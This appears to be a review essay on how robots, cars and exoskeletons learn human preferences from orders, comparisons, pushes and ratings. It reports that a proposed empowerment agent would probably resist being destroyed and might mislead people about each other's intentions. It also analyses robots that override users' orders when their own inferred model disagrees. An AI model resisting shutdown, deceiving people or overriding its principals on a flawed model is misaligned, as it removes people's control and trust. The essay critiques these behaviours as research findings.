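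In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) try to avoid inferring what people want. Their agent, which so far exists only as mathematics and toy examples, preserves people's power to reach a wide range of possible goals, whatever their actual goals are. For each possible goal, it estimates the probability that a person would reach it, reduced a little for delay. It then squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum.

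A passenger who can choose between two destinations and be sure of reaching either has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power. If she can try for any of four but reaches each only half the time, she has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes a few reliable choices count for more than many doubtful ones. When the agent combines the power of several people, it gives the most weight to those who have least, so giving a user extra options cannot easily make up for taking away someone else's last one.

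This agent would also ask for confirmation before obeying some orders, because an order may be a mistake and the person can't change her mind after an irreversible action. Heitzig and Potham calculate how often it should ask in a simple case where the user errs 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the outcome's value by 1%. Their formula puts the user's chance of getting what she wants, discounted for delay, at 89% if the agent obeys at once and 96% if it asks her to confirm once. Asking a second time lowers this figure slightly, since she may make a mistake when confirming.

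Heitzig and Potham list several drawbacks of their proposal. The agent would usually let people pause it but would probably stop them from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help. It might mislead people about each other's intentions if false beliefs helped them reach their goals. It also depends on a model of how people behave and which goals are possible, and that model may be wrong.

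A car that aims only to keep the passenger's options open might offer her a dial for the braking but leave her to set it. Heitzig and Potham mention that the agent could combine their measure with beliefs about people's actual goals, but then it has to decide how far to trust those beliefs when someone's order contradicts them.

### What an agent gains by disobeying

Milli and colleagues simplify that question enough to answer it exactly. Their user knows what she wants, and what she wants never changes, but she sometimes gives the wrong order. At each step she orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. The robot has to learn her weights from her orders, which follow the same kind of formula as the passenger's comparisons.

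Milli and colleagues define the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage as the average extra reward it earns compared with following the order, measured by the user's own weights. In this model, the user still determines the objective even when the robot disobeys, because its only goals are those it infers from her. She loses only the guarantee that it will carry out every order. Someone could therefore want users to have a lot of authority over an agent's reward and less over its individual actions.

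A robot with a correct model does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. After each order, the robot updates the probability of every possible set of weights, scores all the available actions using the average weights, and takes the best. The action the user ordered is among them, so the robot disobeys only when another action scores higher. If the probabilities are right, this cannot lose reward on average, though the robot does better than an obedient one only if it sometimes disobeys.

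This robot would always obey a user who never errs. Each order rules out every set of weights that ranks another action higher, so all the remaining sets rank the ordered action first, and so does their average. If the user sometimes errs, the robot's estimate still approaches her true weights as the orders accumulate, provided the robot did not rule out those weights at the start. In the long run, the robot follows her orders only when they are best under those weights, and it does better by overriding the others. Full obedience is therefore optimal only for a perfectly rational user.

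When a user is less reliable, a robot can eventually gain more by acting on its own estimate of her preferences instead of following her orders. It also takes longer to reach that gain, because each order gives it less information about what she wants. Milli and colleagues found both effects in simulations with ten actions and ten features.

Milli and colleagues also argue that the best robot in theory may not be the best in practice. A robot that averages over possible weights can act wrongly if its reliability parameter, β, is wrong. They compare it with a robot that uses the single set of weights under which the orders so far are most probable. This second robot obeys the first order whenever any robot that infers weights would. A wrong β does not change its actions, because β only rescales the estimated weights.

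### When the list of features is wrong

A wrong list of features does more damage. Milli and colleagues tested a simulated robot with too few features and with too many. When features were missing, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could end up earning less than one that always obeyed. When it had extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, but it still eventually reached the full autonomy advantage.

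Suppose a robot can take three routes. The first is a point below average on both quietness and speed, the second is average on both, and the third is a point above average on both. No weights on these two features make the second route better than both of the others, because the third wins if the weights add up to more than zero and the first wins if they add up to less. A robot that knows only these features will therefore treat an order for the second route as a mistake. If the robot also has a feature for scenery, and the second route is the prettiest, some weights do justify the order. Each extra feature gives the robot more ways to explain what the user asks for.

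Milli and colleagues build a test on this fact. The robot begins by obeying every order for a set period, which was ten orders in their experiment. For each order, it finds the weights that fit that order alone, then checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the same action. If the robot has the right features, the check nearly always succeeds, as long as the user rarely gives orders that no weights could justify. If the check fails too often, a feature is probably missing, and the robot keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate. In the simulations, the robot with this test earned more reward than a robot without it when features were missing, and as much when none were.

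However, the test can miss a lot because it detects only orders that no set of weights can explain. With one feature and ten actions, only the actions that score highest and lowest on that feature can ever be best, so a user who cares about anything else will soon give an order that fails the test. With nine features, any of ten randomly drawn actions can be the best under some set of weights. A robot that lacks just one of the ten features in Milli and colleagues' standard simulation would therefore pass every time and override its user based on a wrong model. The same can happen with a physical robot when someone pushes its arm for a reason that its features don't capture.

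Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. One way to do that is to give the robot too many features.

### Quiet routes and fast routes

Overriding a user can look reasonable. Suppose a passenger wants either quiet routes or fast ones, and the car initially treats both as equally likely. Each of her orders matches what she wants 70% of the time. She orders the quiet route four times and then the fast one. Each order for quiet multiplies the odds in favour of quiet by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and the order for fast divides them by the same amount. The odds are then (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. The car therefore overrides her last order and takes the quiet route.

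If the model is right, this is a good policy. Averaged over all possible sequences of her first five orders, the car picks the route she wants on the fifth trip 84% of the time, compared with 70% for an obedient car. If the right route is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the autonomy advantage is 0.14. The car follows her fifth order about 75% of the time. After many trips, it almost always picks the right route, so the advantage approaches 0.3. Its obedience falls to 70%, the share of her orders that are right.

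Suppose she gave the last order because it was dark and another driver had followed her for miles along the quiet road the week before. The car's only features are noise and travel time, so it still calculates 93%. Its arithmetic is correct, but it drives her down the road she was trying to avoid.

Repeating the order helps only slowly. If she orders the fast route every evening from then on, the car overrides her three times before the number of orders for the fast route equals the number for the quiet one on the fourth evening. If she also takes the quiet route to work every morning, the numbers never become equal, and the car overrides her every evening. The test for missing features would not catch the problem either, because with only two routes, one quieter and one faster, some weights justify whichever one she orders.

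Asking for confirmation lets her overrule the car only if it treats her answer differently from an ordinary order. Suppose the car points out that she usually takes the quiet route and asks whether she is sure, and she says yes. If it counts that yes as one more order that is right 70% of the time, the probability that she wants the quiet route falls only to 84%, and the car still overrides her after she has told it twice. Her yes changes the decision only if the car assumes it is more than 93% reliable. Heitzig and Potham's agent avoids this calculation by committing in advance to obey an order once the user has confirmed it.

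The designers could also consider how bad each mistake would be. If the car wrongly obeys, she has a noisier trip than she wanted, but if it wrongly overrides her, she may be frightened or in danger. Even at 93%, obeying is the better choice if wrongly overriding her is more than about 13 times as bad as wrongly obeying. The designers would have to set that ratio, because the car has no feature for what she fears and so cannot learn it from her orders.

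## Studies of comfort and perceived safety in exoskeletons and cars

Comfort has no agreed physical measure, so engineers have to ask users whether a machine is comfortable. Several studies have done this with Atalante, a powered exoskeleton for people who have lost the use of their legs. The wearer stands inside it while 12 motorised joints move her legs. Engineers can calculate a gait, or pattern of walking, that keeps her upright, but they need her feedback to know whether she likes it.

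Some researchers tune exoskeletons by measuring how much energy the wearer burns. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) also recorded this in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, but it didn't reflect people's preferences because wearers of the Atalante exoskeleton don't need to make any effort. The team relied instead on CoSpar, a program that learns from what the wearer says about each gait.

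### How CoSpar learns from a wearer

CoSpar chooses from a library of gaits that engineers computed in advance. In the main experiment, the gaits differed only in step length, with 15 options between 8 and 18 centimetres. For each option, the program estimates how much the wearer would like it and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. It assumes that similar step lengths feel similar, so her answer about one also shifts the estimates for nearby lengths.

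At the start of each trial, the program randomly draws one possible set of scores for all 15 gaits, favouring more probable sets, and picks the gait with the highest score. The wearer walks until she is ready to judge it, then says whether she liked it more or less than the previous one or has no preference. She can also ask for a step two centimetres longer or shorter, or one centimetre for a slight change. The program updates its estimates and draws again. The possible sets of scores differ widely at first, so she tries many step lengths. As they become more similar, the program keeps returning to the lengths she seems to like.

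Suppose a wearer prefers a step of 14 centimetres to one of 10, then asks for a slightly longer one. The program records that she prefers 14 to 10 and 15 to 14, although she has never walked at 15. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) warn in *POLAR* that such suggestions are less reliable than comparisons, since a wearer may ask for a faster gait and then find it uncomfortable. Suggestions always improved learning in the CoSpar simulations, but the simulated wearers always suggested changes towards a better gait, so those tests did not include this kind of mistake.

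Three able-bodied people completed 20 trials each. Each then walked with the gaits the program had scored highest, average and lowest, in random order, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three rankings matched the program's, which had a 1 in 216 chance of happening by guessing. But this was an easy test, because it only required the program to tell good, mediocre and bad gaits apart. It doesn't show that the highest-scoring gait is better than the next best. One participant also repeated the experiment with two features at a time, first step length and duration, then step length and width, and both rankings agreed with the program's estimates.

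### Six features at once

CoSpar quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Six features with ten values each give a million possible gaits, and CoSpar would have to update its estimates for all of them after every trial. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* introduced LineCoSpar, which considers only a few gaits at a time.

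Before each trial, LineCoSpar draws a line in a random direction through the gait with the best estimate so far. Moving along one line might make the steps longer and slower, while moving along another might make them wider and tilt the pelvis forward. The program considers only the gaits on that line and those the wearer has already tried or suggested. With ten gaits on each line, that makes at most 68 by the thirtieth trial. Because every line passes through the current favourite, the search stays close to gaits the wearer is likely to enjoy.

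Six able-bodied volunteers, all new to exoskeletons, completed 30 trials each. The program adjusted the length, duration, width and height of their steps and the tilt of the pelvis in two directions. The researchers then had each volunteer compare the gait the program had picked as best for them with four random ones, without announcing that the learning phase was over. Four people preferred the program's pick every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one preferred it only once. The total was 20 out of 24, compared with the 12 expected from guessing. The result for any one person is much weaker evidence, since someone guessing would choose the program's pick all four times with a probability of 1 in 16.

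The researchers also looked for a physical measure that would explain these choices. They considered a measure of dynamic stability, in which the body relies on its own movement to stay upright, as in ordinary walking, and an opposing measure of static stability, in which the body stays balanced over the feet throughout. The dynamic measure correctly predicted every choice made by two of the volunteers, but only 13% of the choices made by another, whose preferences the static measure predicted perfectly. Defining comfort by either measure would have served some wearers badly.

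### Gaits the wearer never wants to repeat

CoSpar and LineCoSpar search for a wearer's favourite gait and learn little about the others. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) wanted to map her preferences across the whole range of gaits. This means trying unfamiliar gaits, some of which will feel dreadful. Their program, also called ROIAL, therefore asks her to rate each gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good, and lets her compare it with the previous one. "Very bad" means that she felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that she never wants to repeat the gait.

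The program assumes that each rating covers a range of scores and tries to avoid gaits that fall in the "very bad" range. It keeps a gait as an option if

estimated score + λ × uncertainty > cut-off

where the uncertainty is a standard deviation and λ sets how much benefit of the doubt an unfamiliar gait receives. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.45 in their experiment. With a cut-off of 0, a gait with an estimated score of −0.3 remains an option if its uncertainty is 1, because the total is 0.15. If the uncertainty is only 0.5, the total is −0.075 and the program drops the gait. From the remaining options, it picks the one with the highest expected information gain.

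A negative λ makes the program more cautious by rejecting gaits whose quality is uncertain. In simulations, a λ of −0.45 reduced the number of very bad gaits, and the program still predicted preferences among the acceptable gaits about as well as it did with no restriction. Li and colleagues used a less cautious setting with people because they considered an occasional bad gait tolerable.

While ROIAL was learning, three non-disabled people each tried 30 of 1,750 possible gaits, which varied in step length, step duration and two kinds of pelvic tilt. They then rated ten more. Most of these ratings were within one category of ROIAL's prediction, but always predicting "neutral" would achieve this for every rating except "very bad". To spare the participants, the researchers reasonably kept gaits that ROIAL predicted would be very bad out of the final ten, so the experiment provides little evidence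 of how well ROIAL recognises gaits that feel unsafe.

In the maps, all three people strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvic tilt, but they disagreed about step length and duration. Step duration and sideways tilt seemed to matter most to the two who had used an exoskeleton before, whereas forward tilt mattered most to the newcomer. Experience may have changed what they noticed, or they may have had different tastes, but three people are too few to tell.

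### What three or six people can show

Small samples can show that a method works for some people and that people differ. One wearer with opposite preferences is enough to refute the claim that a measure of comfort suits everyone. But small samples can't show how often a method fails. If CoSpar failed for one wearer in three, a study of three people would still have about a 30% chance of finding no failures.

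At most 12 people took part in the three studies, and none was paralysed, unlike the people Atalante is meant for. The LineCoSpar researchers expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences, and Li and colleagues say firm conclusions would require trials with them. The sessions were also short. LineCoSpar's volunteers walked for about an hour, so their answers may reflect what felt least strange at first rather than what they would choose after a month.

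### Riding with one's own driving

A self-driving car has a source of evidence that an exoskeleton for paralysed people lacks, because many passengers already drive and the car could copy how they do it. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people would want this. Fifteen students drove in a simulator, then returned on another day to ride through some of the same situations as passengers. The car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and the student's own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that the students would not recognise their own drives.

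On average, people preferred a more defensive driving style than their own. Defensiveness here combines features such as the distance to the car ahead, how early the driver brakes, and the speed of turns. Nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style from their own in at least one of the four driving tasks. However, the difference was significant in only two tasks, and in another the average choice was more aggressive than people's own driving. The overall result (p = 0.012) is also less certain than it looks, because the test treats about 60 choices from only 15 people as independent.

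People's beliefs about their own driving were a much better guide to their preferences. In each task, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their own style. The preferred style had a correlation of 0.86 with the style people believed was theirs, but that belief had a correlation of only 0.40 with their real style. One participant, riding in a replay of their own driving, said it left more room than they would have. Some people may also have liked a style first and then assumed it was theirs, which would produce the same correlation between preference and belief.

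Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, ran a similar test on a simulated rural road, using a car cabin that moved with the road. Ten of the 42 participants had to stop because of motion sickness, so the results leave out the people most easily made uncomfortable. Because software controlled the speed while the other 32 steered, the later replay reproduced only their steering.

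Participants then rode with the replay and with three designed styles. A passive style cornered gently and moved over for oncoming traffic, a second kept to the centre of the lane, and a sporty one cut corners and took bends harder. On a ten-point scale, people rated the passive style 8.4 for comfort, the lane-centred style 7.9, their own steering 7.1 and the sporty style 5.8. They also trusted the passive style more than their own replay, and only 18% clearly recognised the replay. Haselberger and colleagues note that earlier research is divided, with some studies finding that people prefer their own style.

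A driver knows when she is about to brake or turn, so she may accept forces that she would dislike as a passenger. Her driving also reflects her habits and skill, and she may cut a corner because she misjudged it. Even an exact model of what she values as a driver would not establish what she wants as a passenger. A better approach is to start with a defensive driving style and adjust it according to her reactions as a passenger.

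Asking her how she drives would not help much either. In Haselberger and colleagues' study, participants' answers to a questionnaire about their driving habits were only weakly related to how they rated the rides, with no correlation stronger than 0.28 in either direction.

### Ratings during the ride

Haselberger and colleagues also asked people to rate how relaxed they felt at fixed points along the road, because immediate reactions are easy to forget by the end of a ride. These ratings ranked the four styles in the same order as the comfort scores given after each ride, and also showed when people became uncomfortable.

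People felt less relaxed when a truck approached, except in the passive driving style, where the average rating barely changed (from 1.34 to 1.31, with higher meaning more relaxed). In the sporty style, the average fell from 0.45 to 0.10. Rain made people less relaxed in both styles, but in the questionnaires they completed after each ride, its effect was significant only for the sporty style. Asking only for an overall judgment can therefore miss problems that people would report at the time.

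Weather also affected how people drove. Replays of their own driving scored slightly better in rain than in dry conditions, perhaps because they had steered more carefully, but the difference was not statistically significant. Basu and colleagues likewise found that preferences varied with the driving task. A car that learns one set of weights on dry, empty roads may therefore choose badly in the rain or when a truck comes round a bend.

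The passive style moved about 20 centimetres away from oncoming trucks. Only 15% of participants clearly noticed that the styles reacted differently to traffic, and 20% noticed no difference at all. The styles also differed in other ways, so the study does not prove that this movement kept people calm. But if it did, many participants could not have said so, and asking them which feature mattered, as Peng and colleagues did with mushrooms, would miss the preference. Repeated ratings could reveal it if engineers also recorded where the trucks were.

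Interrupting passengers for ratings soon becomes annoying, so some researchers give them a hand controller to report discomfort continuously. Using a physiological signal would take passengers even less effort, but researchers would first have to check that it matches the discomfort they report. The energy measurements on Atalante show that a sensor can accurately measure something about the body without revealing anything about comfort.

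### Discomfort that begins at a threshold

Mo and colleagues designed a self-driving car that learns from a signal of this kind, a score for the passenger's emotions. They tested it on three invented passengers, with no human participants. Alice cared only about speed. Bob traded speed against acceleration and motion sickness. Zoey liked speed and did not mind slight motion sickness, but became extremely unhappy once it reached a certain level. They tested each passenger at low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness, which made nine scenarios.

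Learning improved the average emotion score in seven of the nine. There were no collisions, and the separate safety program intervened in 1.6% of the time steps during learning, or about one second per minute of driving. Mo and colleagues report that the method had limitations with passengers with a threshold like Zoey's.

Such passengers are difficult because one second of sickness can outweigh the rest of a minute-long ride. Motion sickness in this model runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting). When her sickness is below 1, Zoey's emotion score is her speed divided by the maximum of 25 metres per second. At 1 or above, the score is −1,000 times her sickness level. If she rides for a minute at 20 metres per second and her sickness stays below 1, her average score is 0.8. If she rides at 25 metres per second but her sickness reaches 1 for one second, her average for the minute falls to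 about −16, so she strongly prefers the slower ride.

The car evaluates rides differently, using a weighted sum of penalties for lost speed, acceleration and motion sickness. Mo and colleagues made the sickness penalty rise steeply just below the threshold, but the car still adds it up over the whole ride. In this example, the faster ride lowers the speed penalty by 9.6 points over the minute, while the one second of sickness adds only about 3 points. If the weights are equal and the rides are otherwise alike, the car picks the fast ride that Zoey hates.

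Weighting sickness more than about three times as heavily as speed would reverse that choice, but the car would then also give up speed to avoid mild symptoms that don't bother her. If the bad moment were shorter, the weight would have to be even higher. The car can't identify this problem from her comparisons, which record only that she preferred the slower ride, not how terrible that one second was.

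ROIAL's ratings suggest a better way to handle thresholds. If Zoey could mark a ride as one she never wants to repeat, the car could learn the boundary of what she accepts and use her other answers to choose among rides within it. The car would still have to find that boundary, which ROIAL does partly by letting people cross it.

### Feeling safe and being safe

None of these studies shows whether people's sense of safety matched their actual risk of being hurt. Haselberger and colleagues' participants judged the sporty style more likely to fail than the passive one, although the same software drove both, with different settings. Their unease may have reflected a real difference in safety margins, but the study measured only their impressions.

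A car that learned only from how safe its passenger felt could become more dangerous. It could get good ratings for near misses she never noticed and bad ratings for avoiding an accident. For example, if it braked hard for a pedestrian she hadn't seen, she might be shaken and rate the ride badly, and training on that rating would teach the car to brake less.

Crashes are also too rare for a system to learn from comparisons how much passengers dislike them. A passenger might compare hundreds of rides without experiencing a crash, and engineers cannot stage crashes to collect the missing data. This is a strong reason to put limits on collisions outside the learned reward, as Mo and colleagues do with a fixed weight on collision risk and a separate safety program.

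The fixed weight gives the risk of collision the same share of the total cost as all the passenger's preferences together. The passenger's weights must add up to one, so learning cannot make all of them larger until they outweigh the collision penalty. But it can still change how much risk the car takes, because it can move weight from comfort to speed. With the equal weights the car starts with, being 2.5 seconds from a collision counts three times as much as driving at 45 km/h when the car could be doing 90. If nearly all the weight went to speed, the two would count about the same.

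This is why the car also needs the safety program, which checks whether the path planned for the next 1.5 seconds leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle. If so, it tries a fixed set of alternative commands and picks the acceptable one that changes the car's speed and direction least. If none is acceptable, it picks the one that postpones the problem longest. Mo and colleagues point out that this does not formally guarantee safety, because the program has to predict what other drivers will do.

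The exoskeleton studies kept safety separate in a simpler way. Engineers calculated every gait in the library to be stable before anyone tried it, and the wearer's answers affected only which of those gaits the program chose. LineCoSpar's volunteers also controlled when each walk started and stopped. These precautions make ROIAL's occasional "very bad" gait tolerable. If such a gait could make the wearer fall, trial and error would be unacceptable, however quickly the program learned to avoid it.

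Preferences can also influence the safety system itself, within limits. In *POLAR*, Tucker and colleagues used people's preferences to tune how cautious a four-legged robot's safety controller was, while preserving its safety guarantees. A car could similarly let its passenger adjust its following distance, as long as the shortest setting was still safe.

Feeling unsafe can lead to danger. Haselberger and colleagues cite research showing that people take over from aggressive automated cars more often because of discomfort, anxiety or safety concerns. A frightened passenger who grabs the wheel may cause an accident, but she may also have noticed something the car's sensors missed. Her feedback should therefore be able to make the car more cautious than its limits require, but not less cautious.

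## Studies of how people correct, compare and rate robot behaviour

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses an example to show how a robot can learn the wrong lesson from a correction. A robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table passes too close to a woman sitting nearby, so she pushes it away. Her push comes while the robot is still moving and shows it which way to go, unlike a rating given afterwards. But this robot's reward has no feature for distance from people. Because the push also brings the arm nearer the table, the robot infers that she wants it to carry cups lower.

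### From a push to new weights

Many robots treat a push as a disturbance. They give way while someone pushes, then return to the path they had planned. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat it instead as evidence that the robot's reward is wrong. Their program bends the planned path in the direction of the push, as if the path were an elastic band fixed at both ends, and assumes that the person would prefer the bent path. It then adjusts every weight:

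new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the bent path − feature on the planned path)

Here α sets how much the robot learns from one push. The robot replans the rest of its movement with the new weights, so the person doesn't have to keep holding the arm where she wants it.

Suppose the robot's reward has only two features, the cup's height above the table and how upright it is, with weights of 0 and 0.5, and α is 1. When the woman pushes the arm sideways, it dips and the cup tips a little, so height falls by 0.2 and uprightness by 0.1. The weights become −0.2 and 0.4. The reward now favours carrying the cup lower and puts less weight on keeping it upright, but still gives the robot no reason to keep away from her. If she pushes the same way again, both errors grow.

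This update works well when the robot has the right features. In Losey and colleagues' first study, ten people with technical backgrounds corrected a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They used less force and pushed for less time when the robot learned from their pushes than when it only gave way. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the other 1.7. They did not find the learning robot more predictable, and one participant said that a hard enough push seemed to make it "fall into another mode". But in each task the robot had only one weight to learn, the one that needed changing, so the study could not show what happens when a push affects something the person did not mean to change.

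### Updating one feature at a time

People find it hard to change one aspect of a movement without disturbing others, especially on an arm with seven joints. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a version of the program that assumes each push is meant to correct a single feature, and updates only the feature that the push changed most. In the example, the robot would change the weight on height and leave the weight on uprightness at 0.5. Someone who wants to change both can push once for each.

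Twelve people, 11 of them with technical backgrounds, compared a robot that updates one feature at a time with one that updates every weight. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Updating one feature at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction in both tasks, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. When both features were wrong, it also brought the robot's final weights closer to the right ones.

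When only the height was wrong, the robot using this method kept the cup at a better angle but ended up further from the correct height than the robot that updated everything. One possible reason is that the program sometimes picked the wrong feature. If someone means to lower the cup slightly but accidentally tips it a lot, the program discards the change in height and learns from the tilt. The researchers found no significant difference in people's effort, measured by how long and how hard they pushed.

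Updating only one feature per push also does little to help the woman who wants the arm to keep its distance. Her push changed height more than uprightness, so the robot would still learn to carry the cup lower. The method limits how much a robot can get wrong from each push, but it still assumes that one of the robot's features must be the reason for the push.

### Checking whether any feature explains the push

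Bobu and colleagues drop that assumption. Their method relies on the idea that people don't waste effort. If the woman had wanted the cup lower, she would have pushed down, not sideways. The program therefore works out the smallest push that would have changed the feature by the same amount, and compares it with the push she made:

β = k / (2(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is her push, u* is the smallest push with the same effect, and k is the number of directions in which a push can vary. As before, β measures reliability, but the program now estimates it for each push instead of assuming one value for the person. A low β means she either pushed clumsily or pushed for a reason that none of the robot's features capture.

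For example, k is 2 for an arm that moves only sideways and up or down. If the woman pushes with a force of 3 sideways and 1 downwards, a force of 1 straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, so β is 2 / (2 × (10 − 1)), or about 0.11. If she pushes down with a force of 1 and sideways with only 0.2, β is 25.

The program also needs typical values of β for comparison. Bobu and colleagues told 12 people which feature to correct, recorded their pushes, and calculated β with and without that feature in the robot's list. When the feature was missing, β was usually close to zero. When it was present, β was higher on average but varied widely. The program uses these values to estimate the probability that a new push concerns a feature on its list. The lower this probability, the less the program changes the weights, and if the probability is zero, it doesn't change them at all.

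In the main study, 12 people corrected a robot that held a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot had a feature for the fault in only two of the four tasks. When the feature was missing, a robot with the check stayed significantly closer to the desired movement than one with the standard update (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. When the feature was present, the check made no measurable difference to performance (p = 0.999).

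That result may be too favourable for everyday use. β varied so much even for meaningful pushes that some of them must look like pushes about an unknown feature. The robot will learn too little from these, and the person will have to push again. The participants had also just watched both the faulty movement and the correct one. Someone who feels uneasy but can't say why will probably push less precisely.

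### When the check is wrong

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through a whole movement. Its tests with 12 people include failures in both directions.

In one test, the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's feature for this added up the cup's height along the whole path, so the best movement by that measure drops straight to the table and then slides along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead, which is a more natural way to move, so the feature did not match what they meant by keeping the cup low. A single demonstration therefore left the robot uncertain about what the person wanted, and it needed all 12 demonstrations to identify height clearly.

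In another test, people guided the arm away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person. From one starting position, the robot correctly had little confidence in any explanation of their movements. From another, some people's paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot became confident that avoiding the laptop was the goal. Its confidence fell when the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, because other people had taken paths that ignored the laptop. A household robot with one user might never receive such varied demonstrations.

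A long list of features makes this mistake more likely, as it does in Milli and colleagues' test for missing features. Bobu and colleagues expect a robot with such a list to need much more feedback before it can tell that no explanation fits all the feedback.

They suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask the person what she meant, or disregard the correction and carry on. A robot that learns nothing from a push still gives way while she is pushing, so she has immediate control over its movement without every push changing its reward. This is a sensible default for a single unexplained push, but a poor response to repeated ones. The woman by the table can move the arm away each time, but the robot will keep coming too close until someone gives it a feature for distance from people.

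### Sliders instead of choices

Comparisons show which behaviour someone prefers but not by how much, so in that respect they give less information than pushes. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) let people answer with a slider. Each end means a strong preference for one of the two behaviours, and the middle means no preference.

Suppose a passenger can choose between a ride that is one point smoother and one that keeps a one-point longer gap to the vehicle ahead. If she chooses the smoother ride and makes no mistakes, the car learns only that smoothness has a larger weight for her than gap. If she instead moves a slider halfway towards the smoother ride, and moving it all the way would mean a difference of two points, the car learns that the smoothness weight is larger by exactly one. People use sliders differently, though, so the car also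 has to estimate how large a difference each person means by a strong preference.

In driving simulations with ten features, the slider improved the match between the learned and true weights from 0.77 to 0.86 (1 is a perfect match) after 20 well-chosen questions. Wilde and colleagues then ran two online studies in which people watched videos of a robot serving a drink. Both studies compared the slider with a three-way choice between the first behaviour, the second and "About Equal". The first study had 18 participants and used randomly chosen questions for this comparison. The second had 14 participants and used the questions expected to be most informative. Participants answered ten questions with each method, then ten more that the researchers used as a test.

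In both studies, the reward learned from slider answers predicted the test answers better than the reward learned from ordinary choices (p < 0.001). The test answers in the main analysis came from a slider too, which may have given the slider an advantage. More importantly, people did not rate the behaviour the robot learned from the slider significantly higher. When the questions were random, the behaviour learned from ordinary choices scored slightly higher. People found the slider harder to use and did not consider it more expressive.

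Better predictions don't improve the robot's behaviour if they only resolve an ambiguity that doesn't affect which movement is best. In simulations by Wilde and colleagues, the choice method already earned 97% of the possible reward, and they suspect that a more complex task would reveal a difference.

Wilde and colleagues' results also suggest that people can't place a slider very precisely. On a scale from −1 to 1, they assumed typical errors of 0.35, based on pilot trials. With errors of that size, someone whose true answer is 0.3 would put the slider on the wrong side of the middle about one time in six. The researchers acknowledge that such large errors may mean their model of how people use the slider is wrong.

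### What people think the agent can do

A person's answer can also depend on how well she expects the agent to perform. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road far from the edge. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly and worse for one that might slip.

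Suppose the cliff road is worth 10 points if the car arrives and −90 if it goes over the edge, while the long road is worth 5. A passenger who believes the car never slips values the cliff road at 10 and prefers it. One who believes it slips one time in ten values the cliff road at 0 and prefers the long road. With β at 1, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that each will choose her preferred road more than 99% of the time. Both passengers assign the same points to each outcome, but a program that ignores their beliefs will infer that they disagree about how bad it is to go over the edge.

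The usual formula scores only what happens in the clips that people compare. Another existing model scores each action by how well things could turn out if the agent acted perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues instead score each action by how much it improves the agent's prospects, given how the person expects the agent to act from then on. A clip's score is the sum of its action scores, and the person still prefers the higher-scoring clip more often.

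Dandekar and colleagues primed participants to change their beliefs about an agent's abilities, and this significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. This is a problem for any system that learns from its users, because their beliefs come from sources the system doesn't record. A passenger might be nervous because of a news story about another company's car, or overconfident after a month without incident.

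Dandekar and colleagues argue that people giving feedback should account for the agent's weaknesses rather than describe ideal behaviour. For example, if a car will still sometimes slip after training, approving a road beside a cliff can send it over the edge. In their simulations, agents often did worse when the feedback was based on perfect performance, and they usually did best when it was based on something close to what the agent could achieve after training.

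Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the agent's loss in a simple case, where each clip shows one action and people answer without error. If a person's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal estimate by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, a difference of one point leads to a loss of at most ten points. However, the ideal estimate depends on how the trained agent will behave, which the user and the developer may not know in advance.

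### Clarifying preferences or steering them

When people's answers don't fit a formula, developers can change the formula, as Dandekar and colleagues propose, or change how people answer. Several of these studies influenced people's answers to some extent. Wilde and colleagues encouraged consistent answers by asking participants, before the first question, to write down their preferences about the drink, the robot's speed and three other factors. Losey and colleagues told participants whether the robot would learn from one feature or all of them, so some people may have adapted their pushes to the method.

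Some help of this kind clearly improves the evidence. A passenger who learns how often the car slips can give a better answer about the cliff road, and she would probably want to know. But a company could use the same technique to make its car seem safer than it is. Passengers would then approve of riskier driving without changing their minds about risk.

Writing preferences down is harder to judge. It may remind someone of a factor she would otherwise have overlooked, but it may also commit her to a quick first answer that she then repeats to be consistent. Slovic's research on constructed preferences makes the second effect a serious possibility, and her answers would look equally orderly in either case.

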